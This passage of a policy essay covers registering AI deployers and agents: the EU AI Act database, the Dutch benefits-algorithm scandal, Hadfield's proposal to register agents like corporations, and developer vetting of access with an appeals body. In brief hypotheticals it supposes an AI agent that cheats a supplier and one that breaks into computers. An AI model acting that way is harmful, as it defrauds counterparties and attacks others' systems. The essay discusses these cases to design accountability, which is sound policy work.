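Most deployers will never need a license for AI, but a government may still want to know who is using it and for what. The EU's AI Act places a narrow duty of this kind on public authorities. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, for example to decide who gets welfare benefits, an authority must register itself and the use in an EU database. It must also check that the provider has registered the system, and may not use the system if the provider hasn't. This is registration in the strict sense, because no official can refuse the entry. The EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027.

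Registration can reasonably start with public bodies, because people can't switch to another tax office the way they can switch banks if they distrust the software. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that scored applicants for risk. An entry in a public register would have let journalists and lawyers find out that the algorithm existed. The EU database will be less useful for policing and migration, because those entries are in a section closed to the public.

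British experience suggests that governments don't always comply with their own registration rules. In early 2024, the UK told central departments to publish records of the algorithms they used in important decisions. The departments faced few consequences for waiting, and that November *The Guardian* reported that none had added a record since the duty began. Dozens of records followed later.

### Registering agents

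With AI agents, a more basic problem is identifying who is responsible for them. Hadfield gives an example, borrowed from Microsoft AI's chief executive Mustafa Suleyman, of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. Over several months, it might sign contracts with suppliers, hire people and set prices. If it cheats a supplier, the supplier may not know whom to sue.

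Hadfield proposes registering autonomous agents the way governments register corporations. A company that does business in a US state must file its name and an address where anyone can deliver legal papers, so a victim doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Agents would similarly have a lasting public identity that can be traced to a person or business. People and companies dealing with an agent would have to check its registration. Private registers could do part of this, but only for their own members, so Hadfield thinks public registration is needed to protect outsiders.

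In Shavell's model, this raises q, the probability of a lawsuit, but does not change y, the injurer's assets. A fraudster could register an agent to a company with $500 in the bank. Hadfield says that if agents later become legal persons that can own property and be sued, they would have to hold assets or insurance. That requirement would be just as useful before then.

The law would also have to define what counts as one agent. A business may run thousands of copies for an hour and then delete them, and listing each one separately would fill the register with useless entries. It would be more practical to register the business and require each copy to carry the business's registration number, much as the taxi drivers in Friedman's example display theirs.

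Hadfield would let officials revoke an agent's registration if it breaks the law or if its training fails to meet set standards. Revoking registration over training standards would turn the register into a license, as would a power to suspend models for being dangerous. Registration suits agents that trade with people who want to know who is responsible for the agent. An agent that only breaks into computers might never be registered, since it has no customers to check its registration number.

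### When a developer decides who may deploy

Some deployers already need permission from a company rather than a government. In November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, launched in February 2026, also gives vetted users more freedom to do security work.

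This is private licensing of deployers. It isn't a license in Friedman's sense, because a rejected applicant can legally use another company's model. How closely it resembles one depends on what other models are available. If a rival offers an equally capable model to anyone, a refusal does little to harm the applicant or protect the public. If no rival does, Anthropic's decision may determine whether a security firm can compete.

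Private vetting has practical advantages because the developer knows what the model can do, can see how customers use it on its servers, and can cut off access within minutes. But a developer also makes different mistakes from a public agency. Since it may face a scandal if it lets in an attacker and loses only a customer if it turns away an honest laboratory, it has reason to refuse doubtful cases. Small or unfamiliar organizations will look doubtful more often.

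Most refusals may therefore be mistakes even if the vetting is good. Suppose that 10,000 organizations apply and 100 of them are malicious. If the developer refuses 90 of the malicious applicants, lets in the other 10, and refuses 5% of the honest ones, it turns away 585 organizations, of which 495, or about 85%, are honest.

A public licensing authority usually has to let rejected applicants challenge its decision. Before the 2026 revision, the California DMV's *California Code of Regulations* provided for a hearing if the department refused a company a deployment permit. No US law gives a similar right to an organization that Anthropic turns down. Antitrust law rarely forces a company to deal with anyone, and the applicant may not learn the reason. If the applicant was developing a competing security product or had criticized Anthropic in public, an outsider would have no way to tell whether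 that had affected the decision.

If a government did the vetting instead, officials could deny the best tools to organizations they disliked. A less drastic remedy is to let the developer decide but give applicants a way to appeal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, when a social media platform removes a user's post, the user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has approved. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage with the body in good faith. A similar body for AI access could require developers to give written reasons, see the applicant's file in confidence and publish how often it disagreed with each developer. Access could stay closed during the appeal so that malicious applicants gained nothing by filing one.
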